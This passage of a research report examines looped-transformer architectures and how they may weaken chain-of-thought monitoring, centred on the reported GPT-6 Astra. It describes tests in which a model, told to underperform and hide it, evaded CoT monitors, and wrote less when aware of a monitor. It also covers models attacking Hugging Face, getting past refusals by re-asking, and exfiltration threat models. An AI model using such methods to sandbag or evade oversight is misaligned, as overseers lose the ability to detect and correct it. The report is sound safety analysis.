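The model answers from the first loop at which this total reaches a threshold the user picks. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 then stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.9 after three. Without a correction, training pushed nearly all the probability onto the last loop, so Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards spreading it out. In principle, easy tokens now use less compute than hard ones, but according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the released code computes every loop before picking which one to use.

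On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the smaller Ouro base model scored 82.4%, against 59.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, it scored 67.4% against 73.2%. The models differed in both computation and training data. With four loops, the smaller Ouro uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model of 5.6 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro, from a different mix of data. Gao and colleagues argue that the larger Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

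Zhu and colleagues ran better-controlled tests on small models. In one, the model had to evaluate a nested expression in arithmetic modulo 23 (where the count goes back to 0 after 22) without showing any working. On the hardest version, with 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8% right. With the same amount of computation, three layers looped four times got 92.2%, and two layers looped six times got 78.0%. Six layers looped twice got 35.1%, about the same as the ordinary model, so the advantage came from repeating a small block many times. Each figure is the best of three runs.

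Another test measured how many facts from invented biographies a model could memorise. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. That fits the weak recall of facts that Saunshi and colleagues saw in looped models. In the full-size Ouro, too, extra loops helped more with calculation than with knowledge. Between one loop and four, its accuracy on the elementary maths questions in MMLU rose from 31% to 79%, while its score on global facts improved by only 8% in relative terms. (The one-loop scores flatter the comparison, since the developers built the model to run four.)

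The arithmetic test is the most worrying result for monitoring in the Ouro paper, because the looped models did better at the kind of work that an ordinary model would need to write down. But the test used an artificial task and small models, and it doesn't show how much writing a full-size Ouro model could skip.

Anyone who downloads Ouro can run it for more loops than its developers intended, but it then performs worse. The larger Thinking model solved 70.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at three loops, 64.7% at four and 39.0% at eight.

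### Loopie and the question of equal cost

Running a layer twice takes about as much computation as running two different layers, so a developer who has enough compute might as well have the extra parameters. Gao and colleagues set out to answer this objection. They used mixture-of-experts models because developers of large models increasingly prefer them. In these models, each token uses only a small share of the parameters.

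Loopie runs each layer twice before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3), while Ouro runs the whole stack and then starts again (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). In a test on the smaller, 6-billion-parameter Loopie model, Ouro's order did slightly better at first, but Loopie's overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens. Loopie's order also suits large clusters, where different chips hold different layers, because a token doesn't have to return to the first chip for its second loop.

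To make the comparison with an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They took a design like Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers that are each 2,048 numbers wide.
2. They halved the layers to 24 and ran each one twice. The amount of computation stayed about the same, but training needed roughly half as much memory for intermediate results.
3. They used the free memory to process twice as many examples at once on each chip, which made the chips work more efficiently.
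4. They spent the time this saved on a bigger model, and settled on 27 layers of width 2,304, because a training step then took as long as it did for the original.

Compared with the original, the looped model's layers do about

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

times as much arithmetic per token. The two models are equal in training time, then, but Loopie gets through 42% more computation in it. Over a test run of 800 billion tokens, the ordinary model led until about 600 billion, and Loopie was ahead from there on. Four smaller pairs of models, matched in the same way, also favoured looping.

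This is good evidence that looping can make better use of a cluster short of memory, but it isn't evidence that a second loop is better than spending the same computation on new layers. A developer whose chips were already running efficiently would presumably gain less.

*Tying the Loop* (2026) cites scaling laws in which each extra loop adds much less than an extra distinct layer. Looping may still be worthwhile, because the parameters it saves can be used elsewhere in the model. Raschka describes a September 2026 paper, *SMELT*, that tried this with mixture-of-experts models of up to 54 billion parameters. *SMELT* looped the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the parameter count. It estimated from fitted curves that such a model needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error.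 That saving is useful, but a lab would hardly fall behind without it.

Developers who weigh the gains from looping against the extra computation have mostly found that the second loop brings most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that the gain from each added loop fell quickly after the second, and the Nanbeige team found that further loops added little while making training slower and less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a way to use more loops and tests it on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. In one comparison of models with 700 million parameters, the average of seven scores rose from 39.0 at two loops to 39.5 at four, and a fifth loop added nothing.

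After pretraining, Gao and colleagues trained Loopie on 2 trillion tokens of worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, first on maths and then on code, with answers of up to 64,000 tokens. The Ouro team had also tried reinforcement learning but saw no significant gain. One problem was that the fast software for generating answers requires a fixed path through the model, and Ouro's early-exit gate makes the path vary. Loopie has no such gate and always runs two loops.

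The finished Loopie model solved 92.1% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 90.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 88.3% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and 93.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. On the 2025 problems, Loopie tied with Qwen at 83.8%, behind OpenAI's model at 87.5% and Nvidia's at 91.3%. Gao and colleagues call this "frontier-level reasoning performance", but every model in the comparison is small. They also stress that Loopie used less than a seventh as many pretraining tokens as the Nvidia models, but that count excludes Loopie's 2 trillion tokens of worked examples.

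### Nanbeige, and looping as a way to fit on a laptop

Boss Zhipin's model runs a stack of 22 layers twice. The company's researchers trained it on 28 trillion tokens, more than three times Ouro's total. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that the model scored 44.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 29.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and 21.1 for Google's Gemma4-12B.

It is unknown how much of this comes from looping, because the researchers also changed the training data and their published tables include no ordinary model trained on the same data. They credit both changes. They also say that two passes kept about 75% of the "token efficiency" of a standard transformer, so the extra capability comes with lower efficiency.

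The Nanbeige team also tried converting a finished ordinary model into a looped one, but training from scratch worked significantly better. If this holds for larger models, nobody can cheaply turn a downloaded flagship into a good looped model. But the team tested only its own conversion method, and other groups have published different ones.

Small models like this one appeal to people who want to run an assistant on their own machine, but looping helps less there than the model's parameter count suggests. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found five bugs that stopped the released version from running on Apple computers. After he fixed them, the model still used too much memory for agent tasks, because the second pass roughly doubles the peak memory that attention needs. By feeding in the prompt in chunks, he fit 2.7 times as much text on a machine with 32 gigabytes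 of memory.

### Do the largest open-weight models loop?

A 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop has little bearing on whether restraint at the frontier still matters. The argument that open developers are the weak link holds only if there are strong open models whose reasoning people can't read.

Outsiders can check whether an open-weight model is looped, because the code that runs it has to repeat the layers. The people who follow these designs most closely give two indirect reasons to think that the leading models of mid-2026 were not looped.

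In July 2026, Gao and colleagues called Loopie "the most powerful open-source looped Transformer to date". Their paper cites the DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3 families as examples of modern mixture-of-experts design, and compares Loopie with gpt-oss-20B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Calling Loopie the most powerful would make no sense if DeepSeek-V4 looped its layers. The paper also says that earlier looped models had not shown a clear path to flagship models with a trillion parameters.

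The second is a remark by Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model architectures. He called Nanbeige4.2 the first notable open-weight model to loop, "as far as I know". He was speaking loosely, since his own gallery includes the earlier Ouro. But he is less likely to have missed a looped DeepSeek or Qwen than to have passed over a small research model like Ouro.

Neither is an audit, and Gao and colleagues had a model to promote. The inference also covers only the models they had in view, not Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Meta's Muse Glimmer or DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) cites the September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash, which is subtitled "Pushing the limits of KV cache compression". The KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and looping normally makes it bigger. DeepSeek's priorities therefore seem to work against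 looping, although a subtitle can't establish how the company built the model.

There is a reasonable case that the strongest open-weight developers had not adopted looping by mid-2026, but there is no good evidence either way about their latest releases. Finding out would require reading the published code.

### Scarce memory, scarce chips and cheap text

Reusing layers saves storage. The weights of the larger Ouro model take up 5.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, while those of an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters take up 20.8. Someone with one modest graphics card may therefore be able to run the Ouro model but not the ordinary one.

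The KV cache eats into the saving, because Ouro has to store two lists of 2,048 numbers for each of 192 layer runs:

192 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 megabytes per token.

A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens then needs about 16 gigabytes, three times as much as the weights. Zhu and colleagues cut this memory to a quarter by keeping only the results of the last loop while the model is writing. The score on grade-school maths stayed at 78.9%, and the score on MATH500 fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Sharing the cache in this way for the prompt lowered the grade-school score by more than ten points. The Nanbeige team also tested a shared cache, got consistently worse results, and released its model with separate caches.

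A developer short of chips, as Chinese companies under export controls may be, gains less from looping than one short of memory, because the loops still have to run in training and in every answer. Such a developer can hope for the modest saving reported in *SMELT* or the better use of each chip that Gao and colleagues report.

Written reasoning is easy to obtain, and text from one model can train any other. Zhu and colleagues taught Ouro to reason from public collections of worked solutions. Part of Loopie's training data came from Nvidia, which had expanded it using Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Hidden states can't be reused this way. Loopie's are 2,304 numbers wide and Qwen3-30B-A3B's are 2,048, and even states of the same size would mean different things to models with different training.

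Nvidia, an American company, also complicates the division between the two countries. Its open datasets supplied nearly three quarters of the text in Ouro's first training stage and all of the text in Loopie's. As far as these papers show, Nvidia has not released a looped model of its own.

Text is easier to debug, too. After its first round of training on examples, the Nanbeige model repeated itself, reflected in circles and failed to stop. The researchers could identify these faults by reading the text. They also marked individual steps as unreliable in records of agents at work and kept the model from learning them, which would be much harder if the steps were vectors.

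But developers also want the text to be short, since every token costs time and memory. The Nanbeige team built this into its rewards. For each problem the researchers set a budget *b*, the median length of earlier correct answers, and in some phases of training they subtracted a penalty from the reward for any answer of length *L* that went over it:

penalty = α × *p* × (*L* − *b*) / (*L*ₘₐₓ − *b*).

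Here *p* is the share of current attempts that solve the problem, *L*ₘₐₓ is the longest answer allowed and α sets the maximum penalty. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and a limit of 50,000, an answer of 30,000 tokens is halfway between the two. If the model solves the problem 80% of the time, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the maximum. On problems the model hardly ever solves, even very long answers receive almost no penalty.

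Even before this stage, training on general answer quality had cut the average output length on a coding test from about 25,900 tokens to 15,200, while accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. Much of the lost text was probably repetition that was of no use for monitoring. But a length penalty favours a model that can do more of its work without writing it out, and developers can apply such a penalty to any architecture.

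It is less clear that hidden computation shortens the text by itself. Raschka describes an August 2026 paper on a "full-bandwidth transformer", which passes its final hidden state to the next token along with the word. A base model of 1 billion parameters with this design wrote shorter solutions to MATH500 problems without losing accuracy, but the solutions were no longer shorter after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

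### What the developers say about monitoring

Only the Ouro paper discusses the question at length, and it presents looping as an improvement. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which models seem to settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. They argue that a looped model's sequence of hidden states is more faithful than a chain of thought because it actually produces the answer.

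Zhu and colleagues tested this by having models judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, a simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly from the model's internal state before the reasoning had made any difference. In Ouro, the answer after the second loop matched the answer after the fourth in only 361 cases. They take this as a sign that the loops help determine the answer rather than merely confirm a decision already made.

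The result supports that much, but it doesn't help a monitor, who needs to know why the model changed its answer. Zhu and colleagues define faithfulness partly by whether altering the reasoning changes the answer, but they say they cannot manipulate the hidden steps, so they observe the answers instead. The test also leaves out the text that Ouro's Thinking versions write, so it doesn't show whether looping makes an ordinary chain of thought more or less reliable.

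They suggest that a developer could screen an early draft for harmful content before the user sees anything, since the model can produce a provisional answer after each loop. That might catch a forbidden answer, but it would not expose a hidden plan behind an answer that looks harmless.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, had signed Korbak and colleagues' appeal to preserve monitorability three months earlier. The two are compatible, because the appeal asked developers to weigh the effects of new architectures, not to stop studying them. But the people who design latent reasoning and the people who worry about it do overlap.

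The other two developers treat the chain of thought as a matter of performance. Gao and colleagues say that reinforcement learning should give Loopie "reliable thinking traces", and the Nanbeige team measures how long the reasoning is and how often it goes wrong. The benchmark tables in their reports cover maths, code, knowledge, office work and following instructions, but include no test of whether someone reading the reasoning could catch the model misbehaving.

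## Did published research bring the technique into a frontier lab?

The looping that OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra resembles the method that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI took the method from them, and researchers had been studying looped transformers for years before Astra. Published work probably made looping easier to adopt, but cost and performance are more likely reasons for OpenAI's decision.

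### A leak and a reply

The Information broke the news on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" had said that the model used recurrent depth. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that The Information compared OpenAI's approach with the one behind Huginn, and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought (CoT) legible.

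Safety researchers reacted before they knew how much looping Astra did. Ryan Greenblatt, who had signed the 2025 appeal by Korbak and colleagues to preserve monitorability, wrote that this, if true, might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Adler's comment overstated the written norm, which did not forbid loops. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh such choices and document them, and the Frontier Model Forum had stated a preference for architectures that need a chain of thought.

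Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2025 appeal, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that CoT monitoring was getting weaker, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's newsletter asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

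Pachocki's reply therefore confirmed a loose limit on depth but not the design, which has to be inferred. If GPT-4 ran 100 layers for each token (an invented figure), Astra could run anywhere from 50 to 200. The forum post's guess that Astra uses three or four loops assumes that one pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

The limit does rule out the most worrying design, in which Astra would pass its final hidden state from each token to the next. Its hidden computation would then be several times as deep as GPT-4's within a few tokens. So if Pachocki's figure is right, and he counted depth in the usual way, Astra's loops run within a single token and do not build up across the text. Astra also writes a chain of thought, which some of the coverage missed. Kahn wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer.

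Greenblatt welcomed the figure but objected that it described only the current setting. He suggested that Astra might have a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run the same model at much greater depth with little or no extra training, and whether Astra's ability to reason silently was already above the trend. He also asked whether the new architecture would make it natural to add far more depth in a later training run. He wrote that he would be much less concerned if Astra used only a few loops and gained little from more.

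Most of the small models in the experiments gained little from running far more loops than they had trained with, which is somewhat reassuring about the effect of raising the loop count after training. But how far the count could usefully be raised depends on the range of loop counts used in training, which Pachocki's statement doesn't cover.

Geoffrey Irving, who also signed the 2025 appeal, questioned whether a limit of this size means much. The circuit complexity experts he had asked agreed that a limit on depth helps only if it is very low, and he thought a depth in the hundreds was "a fake bound". Fabien Roger, another signatory, had earlier proposed a far more generous test, under which a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, according to the post, so a model of that size would need 250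 passes to reach Roger's threshold. Doubling GPT-4's depth would be trivial by Roger's standard, but a limit at that level would still be too high to reassure Irving. They disagree about how much hidden computation a model needs before it can do something dangerous unnoticed, which only tests of the model can settle.

### What the tests found

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The decline also affected full-context monitors, which see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reported the decline "across most output token lengths", so Astra's shorter outputs are unlikely to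 explain all of it.

The table shows four of the comparisons with Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two, and OpenAI ran the other two.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its CoT as instructed, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys a constraint on its CoT (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no CoT (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
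| CoT-only monitor detects deliberate underperformance that the model has orders to hide (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The first two rows measure CoT controllability, or how well a model can change the form or content of its written reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding a certain word. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks, according to Financial Express. High scores are a concern for monitoring because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. AISI found that control still weakens considerably over longer reasoning.

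The third row is the most relevant to looping. AISI gave the models competition problems and made them answer without writing out any reasoning first. For each model, it then estimated a horizon, which is the time a human would need for problems the model solves half the time. A looped model runs all its loops before it writes a token, so this test measures the ability that looping should improve. Astra's horizon was 8.6 times as long as Sol's. AISI warned that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training data.

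The newsletter Understanding AI quotes what looks like a second independent result, that Astra has "8.6x better odds" of doing a reasoning task without a CoT than the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It doesn't name the tester. The number matches the ratio of AISI's two horizons, but that ratio compares problem lengths for Astra and Sol, whereas odds are successes divided by failures. If Fable solved 20% of a set of tasks, its odds would be 0.25, and odds 8.6 times as good would mean that Astra solved 68%. Without a traceable source, the newsletter's number is weak support for AISI's.

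AISI could also generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. In AISI's long cybersecurity runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outsiders rely on were missing.

The last row of the table comes from tests in which OpenAI told the models to misbehave. When told to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions, both models did, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When also told to hide this, Sol still revealed it in its reasoning almost every time, but Astra seldom did. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect whether Astra was secretly underperforming on purpose.

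Monitors did much better when the misbehaviour involved visible actions. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra had information that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote far less, even without instructions to hide anything, and a monitor limited to the CoT missed more of the attacks. A monitor that also had access to the actions caught every attack. A deliberately wrong answer on a test involves no such actions and looks much like an honest mistake, so the CoT may be the only evidence.

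Astra still seems to need its CoT for hard problems. OpenAI gave it secret maths tasks alongside ordinary programming work, choosing ones it could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This fits the forum post's view that Astra still needs its CoT for complex tasks, although AISI's result suggests that fewer tasks now require it.

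OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it judged Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. To the extent that those flags depended on reading the CoT, the drop in monitorability makes them harder to interpret. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI promises in the system card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" but does not say what the limit is.

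### OpenAI's explanation and three dismissals

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI's evaluations showed that it could rely less and less on CoT monitoring. Reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs its rule against supervising the reasoning itself. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining makes them much smarter even without written reasoning.

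Architecture is not among the three causes. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 appeal, had similarly attributed the decline to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. His colleague Mikita Balesni, the appeal's second author, had also backed Pachocki's account of Astra's depth.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them, along with a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI collected each person's account of the reasons the company gave.

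- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a research organisation that it had invited to investigate an attack by its models on the company Hugging Face. Talking to METR, he says, was his job.
- Balesni says that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
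- Wang says that the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not act when she asked to have it removed. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

Korbak believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning about the loss of monitorability. Balesni wrote that the three had been pushing inside OpenAI for "industry-wide commitments" to preserve monitoring, which meant talking to third parties every day. In an open letter, they argued that frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as those companies rely on it for safety. They also denied rumours inside the company that they had tipped off The Information.

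OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, after the open letter, its research leaders accused them in an unsigned statement of a "significant breach of trust" and said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them that the problem was their contact with outsiders. OpenAI's public statements mention only mishandled information and a breach of trust, without specifying the information, so outsiders can't check the charge. As Understanding AI notes, the company would have reason to deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated. The researchers also have an interest in their own version. Wang says her case involved no outside organisation, which makes it harder to explain all three cases the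 same way.

The open letter doesn't contradict Korbak and Balesni's denial in September that looping caused Astra's decline, because it objects to any development that makes monitoring worse. The dismissals are weak evidence of where OpenAI got the technique, but they matter for the norm. Agreements between labs depend on employees who can talk to people outside, and OpenAI had just removed two of the people most closely associated with that work.

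### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

Korbak's name appeared again on an OpenAI publication, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, with a note that he had done the work while at the company. Pachocki was one of its senior authors. The study examined four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data that other models had generated. According to Inc. Russia, it covered changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

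The researchers used two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. They found that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The study's summary doesn't name the architectural changes or give the size of their effect.

The researchers judged pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

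perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower is better. One plausible reason why better prediction helps silent reasoning is that human writing often skips steps. To predict an answer that follows directly after a question, the model has to work it out before the next word.

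Looping can't fully explain the rise in controllability, which began before Astra. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The odds rose 11-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and 8-fold from Sol to Astra. If Understanding AI is right that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra, something else caused the first jump and could also have caused the second. Looping could still have contributed, because extra computation before each word might help a model follow instructions about its wording.

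Reinforcement learning is also an uncertain explanation. The March 2026 study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* found that one common form, which rewards answers that a program can check, cut controllability more than tenfold. At the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long. OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability may reflect different training. One possibility, suggested by Pachocki's point about supervised messages, is that a model rewarded for wording its messages carefully carries the habit into its reasoning.

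For silent reasoning, the case against looping is much stronger, and Pachocki's factor of two doesn't dispose of it. The forum post reports from earlier experiments on open-weight models that a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, twice the layers would multiply the horizon by

2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2.

Astra's horizon was 8.6 times Sol's, which would take about 2.3 times as many layers. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 rather than Sol, so Astra could run 2.3 times as many layers as Sol and still be within his limit if Sol were somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

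That calculation shows only that looping could account for the jump. The experiments behind the 1.3 figure had several confounders, and the post's author, who worked on them, isn't confident in the exact number. The author also expects repeated layers to help less than new ones, as the small-model studies found for some tasks. If AISI's problems leaked into the training data, the jump is smaller than it looks.

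Better pretraining could explain the same jump. draganover argues that lower perplexity in a base model correlates reliably with the finished model's ability to reason without writing out the steps, and that architectural changes can add to this ability. The two explanations overlap because a looped model usually predicts text better than an unlooped one with the same number of parameters, so some of the effect of looping would look like better pretraining.

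Someone with the data could partly test whether Astra's no-CoT horizon reflects more than better prediction. They would plot no-CoT horizon against perplexity for models without loops, then see where Astra falls. If Astra is on the line, looping did little beyond improving prediction. If it is well above the line, architecture or some other change in training must have added something. A cleaner test would train two models, one looped and one not, on the same data with the same amount of computation, at close to Astra's scale.

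OpenAI's September and November positions are compatible if Pachocki's wording is read closely. He said the decline did not depend on architecture changes, which leaves open the possibility that they made it worse. Korbak's statement is harder to reconcile with the November result if the architecture changes in the study included looping. Raschka, whose writing on looped models is more technical than most of the coverage, considers the link between looping and Astra's hidden reasoning much weaker than some headlines suggest, according to Sify.

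Looping probably contributed something to Astra's silent reasoning, but there is less reason to think that it increased the model's control over its CoT. How much looping contributed to the fall in monitorability is even less certain, because the proxies are imperfect. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI nonetheless expects CoT monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the newer model's system card.

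### Why OpenAI adopted looping when it did

Publication alone doesn't seem to have been enough to bring looping into a frontier lab, since labs could have looped their models earlier. Academic groups have studied looped transformers since at least 2023, and Huginn has been public since 2025. OpenAI also did early work on recurrent networks, which Pachocki describes as a precursor to the GPT models. With that background, it didn't need an academic paper to think of reusing a layer.

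The published work on why looped models fail in training could still have saved OpenAI time. Knowing that looping works at 3.5 billion parameters also makes a larger experiment easier to justify. But Huginn uses dozens of loops, so it is a poor guide to a model that probably uses three or four. If OpenAI drew on the literature, it may have used the general idea and the advice on stability more than a particular design. Internal records or an account from OpenAI's researchers could show which papers mattered, if any did.

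The most likely motive is cost. Looping improves the performance of a model of a given size, and a smaller model takes less memory to run. Kahn notes that many business customers were complaining about the price of frontier models. He also cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, though *SMELT* estimated a saving of at most 18% for training.

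OpenAI's earlier research also suggests why a lab would want shorter reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to produce the longer text. For a company answering millions of requests, this added expense is the monitorability tax, and any technique that shortens the text reduces it.

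Cost was already a concern before 2026, though, so it doesn't fully explain the timing. The forum post offers two guesses. The first is the growth of training in which many AI agents work together, since agents might communicate more easily in hidden states than in English. The author admits that this wouldn't obviously favor looped transformers in particular. The second is that labs now spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning and less on pretraining, which makes recurrent designs more practical. That argument is strongest for models that pass a state from token to token, because they can't process a whole text in parallel during pretraining. Models that loop within each token can still process text in parallel, so the shift explains less about Astra. OpenAI may simply have needed time to make looping work at its scale.

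Open-weight rivals could have influenced the decision in several ways, but the case for each is weak. OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Nanbeige4.2-3B or Loopie, because a developer has to choose the architecture before pretraining starts. Both models came out in July 2026, and soon after the Hugging Face attack that month OpenAI was already assessing whether Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability. Ouro came out in October 2025, early enough to be useful, but its largest version had only 2.6 billion parameters.

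OpenAI probably was not trying to catch up with a looped competitor either, since the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026 apparently did not loop. Cheap open models may have added to the pressure on prices, which would give OpenAI a reason to want any efficient architecture. This is a plausible inference from the market, but neither Kahn nor the forum post gives it as a reason for Astra's design.

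Rivals did have some influence on a related decision by OpenAI, which hid the raw CoT from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and a secondary one was to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's output. American AI companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models, and Kahn observes that looping could make distillation harder by leaving less reasoning to copy. But OpenAI was already hiding the raw text, so looping would have added little protection.

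## Does restraint at the frontier still reduce risk if others abandon legible reasoning?

Restraint by the frontier labs still lowers the risk from their own systems, which are the most capable and the first to do AI research. It does far less to reduce harm from models that anyone can download. Whether restraint is worth the sacrifice depends on how much damage one careless developer can do when everyone else is careful, and on how far that developer is behind the frontier.

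### The case that restraint is futile

If every frontier lab keeps its models' reasoning readable but an outside developer publishes the weights of a model that reasons in hidden states, nobody can take that model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines that nobody else can monitor.

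Followers also catch up quickly. AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. They also cost less. At advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

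A single unmonitored model may be enough to carry out an attack that nobody can contain, and careful monitoring of other models would not undo the damage. On this view, frontier labs that accept the monitorability tax gain only a few months' delay.

But much of this argument is about misuse, and readable reasoning never offered much protection against people who misuse a model they run themselves. A criminal who downloads a model has no reason to monitor it to protect others. Open-weight models already help such users. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits without refusing when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it.

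A criminal running an open-weight model would be little more dangerous if the model's reasoning were hidden. Hidden reasoning matters when the person running the model wants to catch it misbehaving, as a company would if it let open-weight agents work on its software. The futility argument is therefore a better argument against publishing the weights of dangerous models than against keeping closed models legible.

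### What appears at the frontier first

Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require planning ahead and avoiding detection, as when a model sabotages its developer's work or copies its own weights out of the lab. If such harms need very advanced capabilities, a frontier lab will face them before anyone else does. Readable reasoning may give the lab an early warning. They note that models pretending to have desirable goals have often revealed this in their chain of thought, and that the text can show when a model has detected that it is being tested.

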